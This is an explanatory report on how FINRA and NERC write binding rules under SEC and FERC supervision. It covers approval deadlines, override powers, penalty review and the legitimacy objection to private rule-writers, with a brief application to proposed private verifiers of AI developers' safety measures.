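# FINRA and NERC as models of government-approved private standard setting, and what they show for AI verifiers

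## Private rule-writers, public approval and the legitimacy objection

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) are private, not-for-profit corporations that write binding rules for American industries. FINRA regulates the firms that buy and sell securities for the public. NERC sets technical standards for the high-voltage power grid. A company that breaks their rules can face penalties or, in FINRA's case, lose the right to do business. Two federal agencies supervise them, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for FINRA and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for NERC. In general, a rule from either body is not binding until the agency approves it.

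### FINRA and the brokers

In 2025, FINRA had 3,184 member firms, 2,832 of them small, and 639,723 registered representatives, the people who deal with customers for those firms (FINRA 2026). Its rules range from qualification examinations to broad duties of conduct, such as the Rule 2010 requirement to observe "high standards of commercial honor".

Membership is compulsory in practice. A firm that wants to deal in securities must register with the SEC, and under the U.S. Code the registration takes effect only once the firm joins a registered securities association, or an exchange if it trades solely there, unless the SEC exempts it. FINRA is the association that brokers join, so expulsion shuts a firm out of the trade. The U.S. Code also requires such an association to be able to enforce both federal securities law and its own rules against its members. According to FINRA's *2025 Annual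 Financial Report* (2026), it expelled one firm and suspended four in 2025, and barred 187 individuals and suspended another 235.

The industry pays for FINRA's work. FINRA had operating revenue of $1,663 million in 2025, after $150 million in rebates to member firms. About 60% came from regulatory fees, which depend mainly on each firm's gross income, trading volume and number of representatives. Another 23% came from charges for particular services, such as examinations and reviews of advertising, and 17% from contract work, including market surveillance for stock exchanges. FINRA's board must approve any new or changed fee, and FINRA must formally file it with the SEC.

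FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, but its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) assumes no income from fines. The board or its finance committee must approve each use of the money. These limits weaken any incentive to punish firms for revenue. But FINRA's ordinary income still depends on how well the firms it polices do, because its largest fees rise and fall with their earnings and trading.

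### NERC and the grid

NERC's authority dates from 2005, when Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section calls for one organisation, certified by FERC, to develop mandatory reliability standards, which are technical rules for operating, planning or protecting the bulk power grid. That grid consists roughly of the transmission lines at 100 kilovolts and above and the power plants that connect at that voltage, but not the local wires that reach homes. One standard, for example, requires companies to train and vet people with access to the computer systems that run the grid. The cybersecurity standards set objectives and let each company choose its technology.

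NERC's compliance registry listed 1,508 companies and public bodies in June 2025, all but 16 of them in the United States, according to a FERC notice in the Federal Register (2026). The figure is probably higher now, because NERC and its regional partners have since finished a three-year programme to register more owners of inverter-based generators (chiefly solar, wind and battery plants), according to the American Public Power Association. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) notes that section 215 also covers federal power agencies, municipal utilities and rural cooperatives, most of whose economic affairs FERC does not regulate. NERC, a private corporation, therefore drafts rules that bind parts of the government.

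The federal regulation *Jurisdiction and applicability*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires every user, owner and operator of the bulk power system outside Alaska and Hawaii to comply with the applicable standards. NERC can enforce a standard subject to FERC's oversight, and FERC can also enforce one independently. NERC delegates much of the work to six Regional Entities. One of them, WECC, warns companies in the western states in its training course *Reliability Fundamentals* that they can face penalties or sanctions for noncompliance. Compliance also costs money. FERC estimates that the paperwork for the cybersecurity standards alone takes 833,369 hours a year and costs about $64 million.

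NERC funds itself through assessments on the electricity sector. These were $78 million in 2022 and will reach $153 million by 2029 under NERC's current plans, according to *Comments on 2027 Business Plan and Budget* (2026), which the American Public Power Association filed with two other groups of public utilities. Even the 2029 figure is less than a tenth of FINRA's current revenue, though the Regional Entities have their own budgets. FERC reviews these budgets every year and accepted the 2026 set on October 30, 2025, according to WECC. The three utility groups stress that electricity consumers ultimately bear the cost.

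### What makes a self-regulatory organization

FINRA and NERC are self-regulatory organizations (SROs), private bodies that write and enforce binding rules for an industry under a government agency's supervision. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* (Hammond, 2016), the fullest comparison of the two, calls this arrangement "audited self-regulation". The word "self" fits FINRA better than NERC, because Congress required NERC to be independent of the companies that use, own and operate the grid, while giving them fair representation in choosing its directors.

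The definition requires both binding rules and supervision. The Federal Communications Commission has approved the American television ratings but does not enforce them, so they remain voluntary self-regulation. A standards development organisation drafts technical specifications that industry may follow or ignore, and if an agency later writes one into law, the agency enforces it. A trade association speaks for its members but does not govern them. The American Public Power Association, for example, can ask NERC to hold down its spending, but it cannot fine a utility for neglecting a power line. A government agency can make rules and judge violations, as an SRO can, but public officials lead it.

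Some bodies are close to the boundary between private and public, including the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors. SEC commissioners appoint its members, and *Exploring the Dynamics of Regulatory Adjudication* (Washington, 2025) classes it as both a self-regulatory organization and an informal federal agency.

The model took its modern form in the New Deal, after the stock market crash of 1929. Congress wanted federal control over finance, the industry was powerful, and supervised self-regulation was a compromise both could accept. It was also cheap, and Hammond judges that today's supervising agencies could not take over their SROs' work without extraordinary increases in staff and budget. Defenders also argue that people inside an industry know it better than officials do and can adjust the rules faster, and that honest firms benefit from strict enforcement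 because a scandal at one broker damages the reputation of all. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Congress has used the same model for futures trading and horse racing.

Agencies supervise private rule-writers largely through two powers, approval and override. A privately written rule binds no one until the agency approves it. Override lets the agency change or delete a private body's rule, or order a rule that the body did not propose. Hammond shows that an agency's power to rewrite its SRO's rules depends on the statute, although lawyers often assume that every supervising agency has it. The SEC can amend FINRA's rules itself, while FERC can order NERC to submit a standard on a stated matter, but NERC drafts it.

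### The legitimacy objection

The legitimacy objection is that private parties lack the democratic authority to write rules that bind others or protect the public. A broker barred by FINRA, for example, loses a livelihood under rules written by private citizens who were neither elected nor appointed by a president. An investor who loses savings because a rule was too weak also had no vote on it, and firms that gained from the weakness may have helped write it.

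Members' consent and expertise are common but inadequate answers to the legitimacy objection. Consent justifies a club's rules because anyone who dislikes them can leave, but a broker or a utility can leave only by giving up its business. Expertise settles many questions, such as how much current a line can carry before it sags into a tree, but not how much more households should pay to make a blackout less likely. That is a choice between competing interests, and an engineer has no better claim to make it than anyone else.

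The risk of capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public, strengthens the objection. Scholars usually treat capture as a problem that public agencies develop over time, but Hammond observes that industry control of an SRO is "an intentional design choice". She writes that a self-governing industry has reason to keep the people the law protects out of the process, burden weaker competitors, and lower standards to what the least careful firms will accept.

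In its strongest form the objection puts four questions to any private rule-writer.

1. Who authorised it? Explicit legislation stands behind nearly every SRO, so FINRA and NERC can point to Congress. But Congress authorised the arrangement and left the content of the rules to others. A voter who dislikes a particular FINRA rule can remove neither the people who drafted it nor, directly, the SEC commissioners who approved it.

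2. Whose interests are heard? FINRA's member firms sit on its board and its advisory committees, and their representatives can act as judges in some disciplinary cases. FINRA presents this access as a source of better rules, and a critic can cite the same facts as evidence of capture. At NERC, the public power associations asked for affordability to become part of the organisation's long-term strategy, and in July 2024 NERC declined. Those associations speak for utilities that NERC regulates, so even the argument for lower bills reached NERC through the industry.

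3. Who can refuse or change its rules? On paper the supervising agency can, and everything then depends on whether it uses the power. Thomas, who favours the model, writes that the SEC rarely edits an SRO's rules. Hammond's central criticism is that the agencies defer to the private bodies and the courts then defer to the agencies, so that a rule can pass through two layers of review without anyone examining it closely.

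4. Who can appeal? A broker whom FINRA disciplines can go from a hearing panel to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The route exists, but it is slow. Washington describes the case of Frank Black, the owner of a brokerage, whom FINRA charged in 2015 with failing to keep records of visits to branch offices and sought to bar for life. The council upheld the charges in 2019, the SEC agreed, and the case was still before a federal appeals court in November 2025. SRO tribunals also deal almost entirely with members, so an investor who thinks a rule too lenient cannot use them to contest it.

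A private body could do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, a statute can give it a sound mandate while its committees hear only from large firms, or the agency overseeing it can hold a full veto but lack the staff to judge when to use it.

The same objection applies to AI verifiers, private organisations that assess whether an AI developer's safety measures are adequate or whether the developer follows them. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before a verifier can call a model safe enough. If the verifier decides, a private organisation has set the level of risk that everyone else is exposed to.

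### The proposed answer and the evidence for it

Thomas and others, who proposed a "FINRA for AI" in 2026, answer the legitimacy objection the way Congress did for brokers and utilities. Private experts draft the rules, a public agency must approve them, and the agency can override the private body when it drafts badly or fails to act. On this view, the private drafters need no democratic mandate of their own, because public officials decide whether a draft becomes law.

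Whether the officials really make that decision is partly an empirical question. Agency dockets, the public files of proposals and orders, show how often the SEC and FERC refuse a rule, send it back or demand a new one. But a low refusal rate could mean either that the agency approves everything or that the private body never files rules the agency would reject. Case histories can help tell which, because they follow a single rule or failure from the first warning to the final order. Writers tend to choose cases that went wrong, so the histories are better for explaining how supervision fails than for measuring how often it does.

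Economic models predict when an industry would regulate itself strictly, for instance when it fears that the government will otherwise step in. Statistical studies test such predictions against data on votes, penalties or misconduct, although they have to infer capture from its effects. Court rulings establish the minimum control that public officials must keep for a private rule-writer to be constitutional, but a rule-writer that meets this standard may still ignore the people it is meant to protect. For AI, the evidence so far consists mostly of bills and proposals. Comparing them with FINRA and NERC shows which safeguards they copy and which they leave out, but no AI body of this kind yet has a record of rules that an agency approved or refused.

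## How a FINRA rule becomes binding

Section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governs how FINRA's rules take effect and what power the SEC has over them. Congress has rewritten the section several times, mostly to increase that power.

### How the SEC's power grew

The 1934 Act left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, while the new SEC held powers in reserve. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", in the hope of never using it. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Maloney Act of 1938 extended this idea to the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade directly with customers and each other instead of on an exchange. The Act let dealers form an association, register it with the SEC and police its members.

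The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, grew out of a trade group for investment bankers and registered in 1939. In *Is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority a Government Agency?*, Karmel (2007), a former SEC commissioner, explains that NASD and the exchanges fixed commissions and dealers' margins, which gave firms a reason to stay and follow the rules even when they were free to leave. The SEC eventually banned the price-fixing, and in 1983 Congress made NASD membership compulsory for almost every broker.

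By then the SEC had an active role in supervising SROs. Before 1975, section 19 covered only the SEC's powers over exchanges and securities, according to a note to the statute on the legal website CustomsMobile. The Securities Acts Amendments of 1975 replaced those provisions with a single system of supervision for all SROs. The amendments let the SEC initiate rule changes as well as approve them, gave it a larger role in discipline, and set the first statutory requirements for who sits on SRO boards.

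FINRA itself was created through a rule filing. In 2007 NASD and the New York Stock Exchange combined the departments that regulated brokers, so that firms would have one rulebook instead of two. NASD proposed changes to its by-laws, and the SEC approved them on July 26, 2007. Congress passed no law to create the new body. Karmel concluded that FINRA could not exist without the SEC's approval, but that it would remain private as long as the industry controlled the choice of its board.

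The Cato Institute describes this history as a gradual "federalization", in which the private body survives but the government increasingly determines its rules. That description fits the changes of 1975, but it fits the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 less well. That act, the main American law passed after the financial crisis, set the SEC's current deadlines for FINRA's proposals and made approval automatic if the SEC misses them. A parallel procedure that Congress added in 2000 for rules on security futures (contracts to buy or sell shares at a later date) has deadlines but no automatic approval.

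### Filing, notice and the legal test

FINRA must file every proposed rule with the SEC, including any change to or deletion from an existing rule, along with a short statement of its basis and purpose. Section 19, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, gives the SEC seven business days to reject a filing that does not follow the required form, or 21 days if the filing is unusually long and either complex or novel.

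The SEC must then publish a notice "as soon as practicable" and let anyone comment in writing. The SEC's time to decide begins when the notice appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Because the SEC could gain time by delaying the notice, Congress set a deadline. The SEC must send the notice to the Federal Register within 15 days after FINRA posts notice of its filing online. If it misses that deadline, the time to decide is counted from the date of FINRA's posting.

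The SEC must approve a proposal if it finds it consistent with the Exchange Act and the regulations under it, and must disapprove it if it cannot make that finding. The Act requires FINRA's rules to aim, among other things, to prevent fraud and manipulation, promote "just and equitable principles of trade", and protect investors and the public interest.

These broad aims leave the SEC plenty of room for judgment. But it must approve a FINRA rule that is consistent with the law, even if officials would have preferred a stricter one. FINRA bears the risk of weak evidence, because the SEC must disapprove a rule when it cannot find that the rule meets this test.

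Other public bodies sometimes have a say. For example, the SEC must normally consult the Treasury before approving a rule that mainly concerns trading in government securities. If the Treasury determines that the rule would make that market less liquid or efficient, the SEC can approve it only after finding that it is necessary anyway.

### Deadlines and automatic approval

The SEC has 45 days from publication to approve the rule, disapprove it, or open proceedings to decide whether to disapprove it. It can extend this period to 90 days if it publishes its reasons or FINRA consents. It cannot approve a rule in the first 30 days unless it finds good cause and explains why.

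If the SEC opens proceedings, it must tell FINRA which grounds for disapproval it is considering and give it an opportunity for a hearing. The SEC then has until day 180 to decide, or day 240 with an extension on the same conditions as before. All these periods run from the original publication, so if the SEC opens proceedings on day 90, it has 90 days left before the ordinary deadline.

If the SEC misses the first deadline or the final one, the law treats the rule as approved. A rule the SEC never considers is therefore approved, even though the SEC must disapprove a rule it has studied and is still unsure about.

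A reasonable argument for automatic approval is that without it, the SEC could block a proposal by not acting on it, and would never have to issue a decision that FINRA could challenge. But automatic approval weakens the answer to the legitimacy objection, because a rule can bind brokers without any public official having judged it. The SEC can easily prevent this by opening proceedings, which gives it more time without committing it to any outcome.

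### Rules that take effect on filing

Some rules do not need advance approval. A rule can take effect on the day FINRA files it if it interprets an existing rule, sets a fee, or concerns only FINRA's own administration. The SEC can add other categories by regulation, and it can put any rule into force at once when investors or markets need urgent protection.

FINRA decides which filings to designate for immediate effect, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend the change. The SEC can do so without a prior hearing, but it must then hold the same proceedings as for a disputed proposal. Anything FINRA did under the rule before the suspension remains valid. The SEC can therefore object to changes in fees, which provide most of FINRA's income, only after they take effect.

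FINRA uses this route often. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page lists eight new filings from October 26 to December 1, 2026, and seven of them took effect immediately. Several only adapted existing rules to overnight trading. Others had more substance, including one on binary options, which pay a fixed amount or nothing depending on an outcome. The eighth, which would change FINRA's by-laws, needs approval.

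Five weeks is too short to give a reliable rate, but the list suggests that advance approval covers a smaller share of FINRA's rule changes than the general principle implies. Some exceptions are harmless. In April 2026, FINRA used immediate effectiveness to start sending firms its requests for information through an online portal instead of by mail, as FINRA's *SEC Requests Comment on Proposal to Facilitate Capital Formation* (2026) explains.

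### One filing from start to finish

The proposal SR-FINRA-2026-002, which amended two corporate financing rules, needed advance approval and took nearly the full 180 days. Rule 5110 regulates what brokerage firms can earn from underwriting, or helping a company sell securities to the public. A firm can go ahead with such a sale only after FINRA says it does not object to the terms. Rule 5123 requires firms to send FINRA the documents they use in many private sales of securities.

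Underwriters sometimes take part of their pay in the company's own securities, so FINRA needs a way to value them. Where no public offering price existed, the old rule gave a security a value only if it had a "bona fide public market", which depended on trading volume and the value of the shares available to trade. Without that market, a firm needed an exemption to accept the security as pay. FINRA proposed to use the closing market price instead.

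FINRA also wanted to write into Rule 5110 some exemptions that its staff had been granting case by case. One covered deals in which an underwriter's affiliate lends a company money and takes shares in return, and the underwriter then sells those shares to the public. Under the change to Rule 5123, firms would no longer have to file documents for private sales to certain family offices and other entities with more than $5 million. The SEC had added both groups to its definition of sophisticated investors in 2020.

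The changes were narrow. FINRA counted 33 requests for the relevant exemptions among 2,402 public offerings from 2022 through 2024 and had granted most of them, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2026). It consulted on the changes in December 2024, received six comments, and filed the proposal with the SEC on January 22, 2026. The SEC published it eight days later.

| Days after publication | Date in 2026 | Legal deadline | What happened |
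|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | January 30 | None; the clock starts | The notice appeared in the Federal Register |
| 45 | March 16 | First decision | FINRA had agreed to an extension on March 12 |
| 90 | April 30 | First decision, if extended | The SEC had opened proceedings on April 23 |
| 180 | July 29 | Final decision | The SEC had approved the rule on July 24 |
| 240 | September 27 | Final decision, if extended | The SEC did not need the extension |

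The SEC's April 23 release, *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2026), neither approved nor rejected the proposal, and the SEC wrote that it had not reached any conclusions. The law required it to give notice of the possible grounds for disapproval, and it named only the general question of whether the proposal was consistent with the Exchange Act. The SEC probably issued the order more because of the deadline than because of any doubt about the rule, since the proposal would have become law automatically a week later.

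The SEC asked for comments by May 19 and rebuttals by June 2, and received none. Its *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), issued on July 24, cites two letters from the earlier comment period. Both supported the proposal and came from industry groups that had also taken part in FINRA's own consultation. The order cites no letter from an investor or from a company that pays underwriters.

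Much of the order's reasoning also came from FINRA. To justify the new exemptions, the SEC relied on FINRA's view that the old case-by-case system had worked well for companies and investors. It also relied on FINRA's judgment that family offices did not need the extra protection, and it offered no data of its own on either point. This looks like the deference that Hammond criticises in *Double Deference in Administrative Law*, although a light check may be reasonable for a small technical change that nobody opposed. A similar order on a disputed rule would be stronger evidence that the SEC rubber-stamps FINRA's rules.

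The SEC's Division of Trading and Markets issued both the April and the July orders under authority delegated by the commissioners, who therefore did not have to vote themselves. The public officials who made the rule binding were staff, one step removed from the commissioners whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms.

The SEC approved the changes substantially as FINRA had proposed them, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FINRA Rule 5110 and Rule 5123 Amendments Approved by the SEC* (2026). FINRA then set the effective dates. The change on private sales took effect on October 21, 2026, and the underwriting changes follow on December 21, two years after the first consultation.

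The time a filing takes is a poor guide to its importance. FINRA's new margin rules for day traders, who buy and sell the same security within a day, matter more directly to ordinary investors because they end a requirement to keep at least $25,000 in an account. FINRA filed the rules on December 29, 2025, and had approval by April 14, 2026. After FINRA amended the timetable for putting them into practice, the SEC (2026) accelerated approval and invited comments on the amendment in the same document.

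A slower proposal concerned capital acquisition brokers, firms that help companies raise money but do not hold customers' accounts. It took eight months, from June 2025 to February 2026, and the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) approved an amended version. FINRA can revise a proposal while the SEC is considering it, so the version the SEC approves may differ from FINRA's first draft.

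### Override

When FINRA files a proposal, the SEC can accept or reject the text but cannot rewrite it. To change FINRA's rules itself, the SEC must use section 19(c), which lets it "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them. It can do so to ensure that FINRA is run fairly, to make the rules comply with the law, or to further the purposes of the Exchange Act in some other way. The SEC can use this power even if FINRA has not proposed anything or done anything wrong.

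The SEC must do more to override a FINRA rule than to approve one. It must publish the exact text it wants, with its reasons, then accept written comments and give people a chance to speak, keeping a transcript of what they say. When it adopts the change, it must state the facts behind its decision and explain its conclusions on any that people disputed. The U.S. Code adds these steps to the ordinary procedure for federal regulations and sets no deadline for the SEC to act.

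Inaction by the SEC therefore favours FINRA, because new proposals go through and old rules stay in force unless the SEC acts. The SEC's power to override FINRA's rules means that FINRA cannot block a change simply by refusing to draft it, but the SEC has to want the change enough to do the work itself.

A rule that the SEC changes in this way is still legally a FINRA rule, and FINRA enforces it like any other. The SEC can also write its own regulations for brokers, which often lets it achieve the same result without changing FINRA's rulebook. Counting only overrides would therefore understate the SEC's influence.

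### Review of discipline and sanctions on FINRA

The SEC also supervises how FINRA applies its rules. FINRA must report each final penalty and each refusal of membership to the SEC. The person or firm concerned has 30 days to ask for a review, and the SEC can also start one itself. The penalty stays in force during the review unless the SEC orders otherwise.

In a disciplinary case, the SEC asks whether the person did what FINRA found, whether that broke the rules, and whether FINRA applied the rules in a way consistent with the purposes of the Exchange Act. It can uphold the penalty, set it aside or send the case back. It can also cancel or reduce a penalty that is excessive or that burdens competition without good reason.

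The statute does not mention increasing a sanction, so SEC review protects brokers from harsh treatment better than it protects investors from lenient treatment. If the SEC thinks FINRA was too lenient, it can bring its own case, and for wilful violations it can suspend or expel a firm or bar an individual.

By law, FINRA must follow the Exchange Act and enforce the rules against its members. If it breaks the law, or fails without a reasonable excuse to enforce the rules, the SEC can, after a hearing, censure it, restrict its activities, or suspend its registration for up to a year or revoke that registration. The SEC censured NASD in 1996.

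Revocation is much harder to imagine, because it would leave thousands of firms without the membership they need to stay in business. The SEC can act more precisely against individuals, by removing or censuring a FINRA officer or director who wilfully breaks the rules, wilfully abuses the position, or fails without a reasonable excuse to enforce them.

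## How a NERC standard becomes binding

For almost forty years, NERC's standards for the grid were voluntary. In 2005, Congress created a procedure for making them binding that broadly resembles the SEC's. But unlike the SEC, FERC cannot write a rule itself if it dislikes NERC's draft.

### From voluntary rules to the blackout of 2003

In 1962, utilities set up an informal committee that wrote voluntary operating guides for the lines connecting their networks. After a 1965 blackout across the Northeast, the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, recommended a stronger organisation. In 1968, the industry founded the National Electric Reliability Council, which later became NERC. The council relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest, as the FERC lawyers First and Faugust (2025) explain in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*. A failure on one company's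 lines can spread to its neighbours, so every company had reason to want the others to be careful.

Self-interest became a weaker safeguard as the industry grew more competitive. A company that cuts back on tree trimming or training keeps all the savings, while its neighbours bear part of the risk. In 1997 and 1998, a panel at NERC and a Department of Energy task force both concluded that the standards had to become mandatory. NERC redesigned itself, borrowing heavily from the SEC's model, and led the drafting of legislation that would give it legal authority. Utility associations and large industrial customers supported the text, and several bills in Congress included it, but none passed.

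On August 14, 2003, a power failure across eight states and parts of Canada cut off electricity to more than 50 million people and caused about $10 billion in economic losses. A joint American and Canadian task force found that violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly to the blackout. Trees had touched transmission lines. Operators lacked the alarms and other tools to see what was happening on the grid, and they had too little training to react in time and warn neighbouring systems. NERC noted in its own report that earlier large blackouts had involved the same problems.

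The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act and used NERC's draft almost word for word. The industry therefore largely wrote the law that governs it, although that law also placed it under a federal agency that can fine it.

Trees have not caused a cascading outage, one that spreads from system to system, in the two decades since. First and Faugust leave open whether this is due to the mandatory standards or "sheer luck." Blackouts in Florida in 2008 and the Southwest in 2011 had other immediate causes, but in both, operators again lacked a clear picture of the grid.

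In 2002, Senator Tom Daschle proposed that FERC set reliability standards itself, much as it regulates electricity markets. Senator Craig Thomas objected that the work was very technical and would take a lot of staff and money. He also feared that Canada and Mexico, whose grids connect to the American one, would not accept rules from a U.S. agency. Congress chose Thomas's approach. Moot (2010) concludes in *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC?* that Congress deliberately chose not to let FERC write standards. Moot is a former FERC general counsel who has since represented utilities.

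### Certification of one national body

Section 215 lets FERC certify a single "Electric Reliability Organization". To qualify, an applicant must be able to develop and enforce standards that keep the grid adequately reliable. Its rules must make it independent of the companies it regulates, share its costs fairly among electricity users, and provide for public comment and a balance of interests when it writes standards. FERC certified NERC in 2006, and NERC must now submit an assessment of its own performance every five years.

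Congress also limited what a standard can require. A standard can cover the operation and cybersecurity of existing equipment and the design of planned additions, but it cannot require a company to expand its part of the grid, such as by building new power plants or transmission lines.

### The test for approval

NERC must file every new or changed standard with FERC. Under the U.S. Code, FERC "may approve" a standard that it considers just, reasonable and in the public interest, and that does not unduly favour or burden anyone. The word "may" gives FERC more discretion than the SEC, which must approve any FINRA rule that is consistent with the Exchange Act.

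The test combines phrases from older parts of the Federal Power Act that did not concern reliability, so FERC had to decide what they meant for a technical standard. *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006), usually called Order 672, set out its answer. A standard must pursue a stated reliability goal by technically sound means. It should make clear who has to do what, and include an objective measure of compliance. FERC also considers whether the timetable is reasonable and whether NERC's process was open and fair.

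Under Order 672, a standard does not have to match the industry's best practice, and NERC can take costs and the size of companies into account. But NERC cannot settle for the "lowest common denominator", the least effective practice in North America, if that would not protect the grid. If NERC balances reliability against other public interests, such as environmental goals, it must explain how. NERC therefore makes the first judgment about how much reliability is worth, and FERC decides whether to accept it.

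Section 215 requires NERC to take public comments while it develops a standard, but does not require FERC to take them again. FERC promised to take comments anyway, except in extraordinary circumstances. But it expects objectors to have raised their concerns with NERC first, and warned that it would have little sympathy for those who chose not to take part. A consumer group without the engineers to follow NERC's drafting would therefore be in a weak position when a standard reached FERC.

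### Technical judgment and competition

FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. NERC and some utilities wanted FERC to presume that a standard met the legal test if it came from an accredited process for reaching industry consensus. FERC refused, saying that NERC has to justify each standard and that a fair process can still produce a bad one. In 2010 FERC added that it would have nothing to give weight to if NERC did not explain its technical reasoning.

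NERC's judgment has still prevailed on important questions. FERC's staff thought NERC's first standard on keeping trees away from power lines was too lax and suggested an alternative. NERC described the technical work behind its version and argued that the alternative would be an "exorbitant and unnecessary burden". FERC sided with NERC and cited its expertise, as Moot recounts. Congress wrote this deference into the statute, and *Double Deference in Administrative Law* distinguishes it from deference that agencies practise by choice.

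Giving due weight to NERC's expertise makes less sense if that expertise no longer fits the grid. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2024) argues that self-regulation was good enough when regulated monopolies ran nearly every part of the electricity business, but that NERC has not adequately adopted the new approaches that wind and solar power require.

FERC must not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. A technical rule can help one company at another's expense. For example, a standard might require power plants to supply reactive power, which supports the grid's voltage, and a plant that does so may have less ordinary electricity to sell. If established utilities had final authority over such rules, they could use them against newer rivals. FERC weighs the effects on competition case by case, having declined to define competition or adopt a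 general formula.

### Remands and directives

If FERC disapproves any part of a standard, it must remand the whole standard to NERC. In 2020, for example, FERC considered a proposal to delete two requirements from a standard on the limits of electrical equipment. It agreed with one deletion but not the other, so it concluded that it had to send the whole standard back.

Under section 215(d)(5), FERC can also issue a directive ordering NERC to submit a new or changed standard on "a specific matter", either on its own motion or after a complaint. FERC can explain the problem and suggest a solution, but NERC writes the text and can propose an alternative that works equally well. The statute has no provision on deadlines for NERC's response. FERC gave itself the power to set them in its regulations, for both directives and remands, but the deadlines must leave time for NERC's public process.

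FERC often approves a standard and orders NERC to improve it at the same time. In *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), known as Order 693, it approved 83 of the first 107 standards NERC filed. According to First and Faugust, it also ordered changes to 56 of those 83. One commenter objected that Congress had not given FERC the option of conditional approval. FERC replied that it was taking two separate actions, both allowed by the statute. The 56 standards took effect as written, and NERC had to start improving them.

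While NERC redrafts a remanded standard, the old one stays in force, or there is no standard at all. FERC can avoid this by approving an imperfect standard and directing NERC to strengthen it, which probably helps explain why it has issued hundreds of directives but only a handful of remands.

### Penalties

NERC can penalise a company for violating a standard after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It must then file the penalty and the record of the case with FERC, and the penalty can take effect no earlier than the 31st day after the filing. The company has 30 days to ask FERC for a review, which FERC can also start itself. A review does not suspend the penalty unless FERC orders a stay. In 2025, FERC itself could impose at most $1,584,648 per violation per day.

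After reviewing a penalty, FERC can affirm, set aside, reinstate or modify it, or send the case back to NERC. The U.S. Code does not limit "modify" to reductions, so FERC could arguably increase a penalty. The Exchange Act, by contrast, mentions only cancelling or reducing FINRA's penalties.

A lenient penalty may still go unreviewed, because only FERC or the penalised company can start a review, and the company has no reason to ask for one. Some commenters wanted FERC to review the largest penalties automatically, but FERC chose to decide case by case.

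### How FERC's powers differ from the SEC's

The two agencies' powers differ most when an agency wants a different rule or fails to act.

| | SEC and FINRA | FERC and NERC |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The SEC must approve a rule that is consistent with the Exchange Act | FERC may approve a standard that meets the legal test |
| Deadline for the agency | 45 days, or up to 240 with extensions and proceedings | None in section 215 |
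| If the agency does not act | The law treats the rule as approved | The standard does not take effect |
| Effect before approval | Some rules take effect on filing | None |
| If the agency wants a different rule | It can write the text itself | It can order NERC to submit a standard |

An agency's delay therefore has opposite effects in the two systems. FERC has no deadline, and in 2007 it put off a decision on 24 of NERC's first 107 standards until it had more information.

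FERC's system answers the legitimacy objection better than the SEC's does, because no reliability standard can bind a company until public officials have decided to approve it. But FERC can delay a standard that the grid needs without missing any statutory deadline.

FERC cannot rewrite a standard, but it can change the internal rules of NERC, including the procedures for developing standards. It can propose a change itself, take comments, and put the change into effect if the change meets the legal test.

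Congress had other models, and Moot points to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which supervises futures exchanges. The commission must first ask an exchange in writing to change a rule, but if the exchange does not, the commission can make the change itself after an opportunity for a hearing. With a similar power, FERC could have let NERC draft a standard first, then written the standard itself if NERC did not.

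### When the agency and the private body disagree

FERC needs NERC's cooperation to get the standards it wants, whereas FINRA cannot veto a rule that the SEC wants. By 2010, FERC doubted that NERC would always cooperate. Industry participants vote on NERC's drafts, and they could reject a standard that FERC had ordered.

In March 2010, FERC ordered NERC to change its procedures so that a vote could not prevent it from complying with a FERC directive. NERC and several trade associations protested that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards. FERC denied this, saying that NERC had to respond to a directive but could choose how. Anyone who objected to a directive could ask FERC to reconsider and then go to court, but NERC had to comply once the directive was final.

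Joseph Kelliher, a former FERC chairman, disagreed, arguing that NERC has a duty to withhold a standard that it does not believe meets the legal test. Moot adds that NERC may discover only during drafting that there is no sound way to do what FERC wants, and its board would then have to propose something it opposes. This is a problem for a body that Congress chose for its independent expertise. But if NERC could decline, companies could keep a weak standard in force by voting against every replacement.

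NERC first drafted a procedure under which it would report a failed vote to FERC. In 2011, FERC approved a stronger version that lets NERC's board act if the normal process does not produce a standard that answers a directive. The board can hold a new vote with a lower threshold or order a draft that complies.

The board first used this power in 2024, for a standard on inverter-based generators. NERC's investigations had found that an ordinary grid fault could make many of these wind, solar and battery plants disconnect or briefly stop supplying power at the same time. FERC ordered new standards in 2023, with deadlines in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Industry participants then repeatedly voted down a standard that would require plants to keep running through such disturbances, because they disagreed about exemptions for existing equipment. After the board intervened, NERC filed the standard on time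 in November 2024. The board used the power again in 2025 for cold-weather standards, which had become urgent after winter failures in 2011 and 2021.

These procedures ensure that FERC gets a response, but FERC may not consider it adequate. FERC could keep remanding a standard, and NERC could keep sending back versions that FERC rejects. The U.S. Code lets FERC take "necessary or appropriate" action against NERC to enforce an order, but FERC cannot write the missing text itself. Until one side gives way, the public has only the old standard, or none. Moot expects such standoffs to be rare if FERC defers appropriately, and regards them as a consequence of the balance that Congress chose.

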